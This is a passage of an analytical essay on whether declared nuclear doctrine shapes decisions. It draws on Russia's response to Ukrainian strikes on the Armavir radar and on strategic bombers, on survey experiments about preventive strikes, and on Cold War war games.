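| Massed air attack crossing the border | Not yet a condition | Does not fit, because the drones took off inside Russia |

The radar is a stronger case than the bombers. Ukraine clearly acted against a military facility, and Russia would find it harder to launch on warning if it couldn't detect missiles from one direction. But Russia has other radars and some warning satellites, so temporarily losing Armavir would probably not have caused the breakdown of the nuclear response that the clause describes. Bombers are even less essential, since missiles on land and in submarines carry most of Russia's long-range warheads. Ukraine was also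 defending itself against an invasion, not committing aggression, though Moscow would not describe the war that way.

Russian officials did not claim that either attack had met a nuclear threshold. After Armavir, the loudest reaction came from Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former head of the space agency, who blamed the United States and warned that strategic security among the nuclear powers could collapse. American officials told Kyiv they were worried. On 5 June Putin reminded foreign journalists that under its nuclear doctrine Russia might use all available means if someone's actions threatened its sovereignty or territorial integrity, but he was answering a question about Western weapons for Ukraine.

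After the raid on the bombers, the Russian Defence Ministry called it a terrorist attack and admitted that several aircraft had caught fire. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that the planes were damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would repair them. President Trump said Putin had told him "very strongly" that he would have to respond, and Medvedev promised retribution. Russia retaliated with large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities.

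Ryabkov's answer shows how much a government can control whether its own condition seems to have been met. He played down the damage, which reduced the pressure to retaliate and made it harder to argue that Ukraine had disrupted Russia's nuclear forces. A government that wanted to escalate could have described the same burned aircraft as an attack on its deterrent.

Another stated condition was tested even sooner. Taranov reports that on 19 November 2024, the day Putin approved the new policy, Putin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov said it allowed a nuclear response if Ukraine used Western non-nuclear long-range missiles against Russia. By Moscow's account, Ukraine fired American-made missiles into the Bryansk region that same day. Two days later Russia hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new ballistic missile that carried no nuclear warhead. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general whom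 Taranov quotes, thought supplying anti-ship missiles to the Houthis in Yemen would be a more effective reply than nuclear threats that the West did not believe.

### Experiments on preventive strikes

Unlike history, experiments can vary one circumstance at a time. In a 2013 article in the *American Political Science Review*, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks told people in Britain and the United States that a country was developing nuclear weapons and would soon have its first bomb. They randomly described the country as a democracy or an autocracy, then asked whether respondents would support a strike on its nuclear sites. The type of government made a considerable difference. About 34 percent of British respondents supported attacking an autocracy and 21 percent a democracy, compared with about 53 and 42 percent of Americans. Roughly half of the Americans were therefore willing to use force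 against a capability that did not yet exist.

That strike was conventional, but in the same journal and year Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino studied nuclear use against a new capability. Their American respondents read a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and the United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles.

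| Chance of success, nuclear strike | Chance of success, conventional strike | Preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About 19% |
| 90% | 70% | About 39% |
| 90% | 45% | About 51% |

In a survey experiment about a strike on al-Qaeda, public aversion to using nuclear weapons weakened quickly as their military advantage grew. This matters for Arden, whose generals might argue that only nuclear weapons could reach Belmark's system. But al-Qaeda could not retaliate with hundreds of warheads, and many respondents would have assumed that it intended to use its bomb, so the experiment probably overstates support for a preventive strike on a nuclear power.

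War-game players have been more cautious than the survey respondents. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied declassified records of war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War, and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even after fighting had begun. Players know that nobody will die, which could make them bolder or less serious than a real president. But many of these players, unlike the survey respondents, held jobs close to the real decision.

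### Whether published wording governs what leaders do

Published policy can shape a decision long before a crisis by influencing which plans officers prepare. In 1963, the Joint Chiefs needed more than four months to write a plan for conventional strikes on a handful of Chinese plants. A president who wanted a preventive nuclear strike at short notice would depend heavily on earlier planning, which staff are less likely to have done if their government has always described nuclear use as a response to attack. This argument is limited because secret guidance can differ from public policy, but officers, lawyers and ministers also read the public version.

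Allies also treat the wording as important. When Presidents Obama and Biden considered promising not to use nuclear weapons first, several allied governments lobbied against the change. Their lobbying suggests they thought declarations affected American behaviour or what Russia and China expected.

Public warnings can also make it harder for leaders to do nothing. In September 1962 Kennedy warned publicly that Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba would raise the gravest issues. On the first day of the crisis he told his advisers that he should have said the United States did not care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. He was still free to choose how to respond, and he picked one of the milder military options.

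Sceptics have equally concrete evidence that declarations are easy to make and to withdraw. In June 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first. NATO governments did not believe it, and in November 1993 Russia abandoned the promise in a new military doctrine. Leaders can also keep the text and reinterpret it, as American officials did when they said that the 2018 list of attacks merely clarified existing policy. In Russia the president approves the doctrine, decides whether its conditions have been met and gives the order to use nuclear weapons.

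Russia's restraint in 2024 and 2025 does not settle the argument in the sceptics' favour, because its conditions permit nuclear use without requiring it. The strikes do disprove the cruder belief that meeting a condition will bring a nuclear response. They also suggest that leaders consider whether nuclear use would improve or worsen their position, a question the text leaves out. Each such episode makes the next Russian warning less credible in Kyiv and Western capitals, which may give Moscow a reason to act on one eventually.

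The wording of a declared nuclear policy probably has the most influence in peacetime, on staffs and allies, and the least on a leader who believes he is about to lose his deterrent. A good test would be a case in which a leader wanted to use nuclear weapons but his published policy forbade it. China is the closest case, since its small arsenal was vulnerable to a first strike for decades after 1964 and it never used a nuclear weapon. Its restraint was consistent with its no-first-use pledge, but fear of American or Soviet retaliation would have produced the same result.
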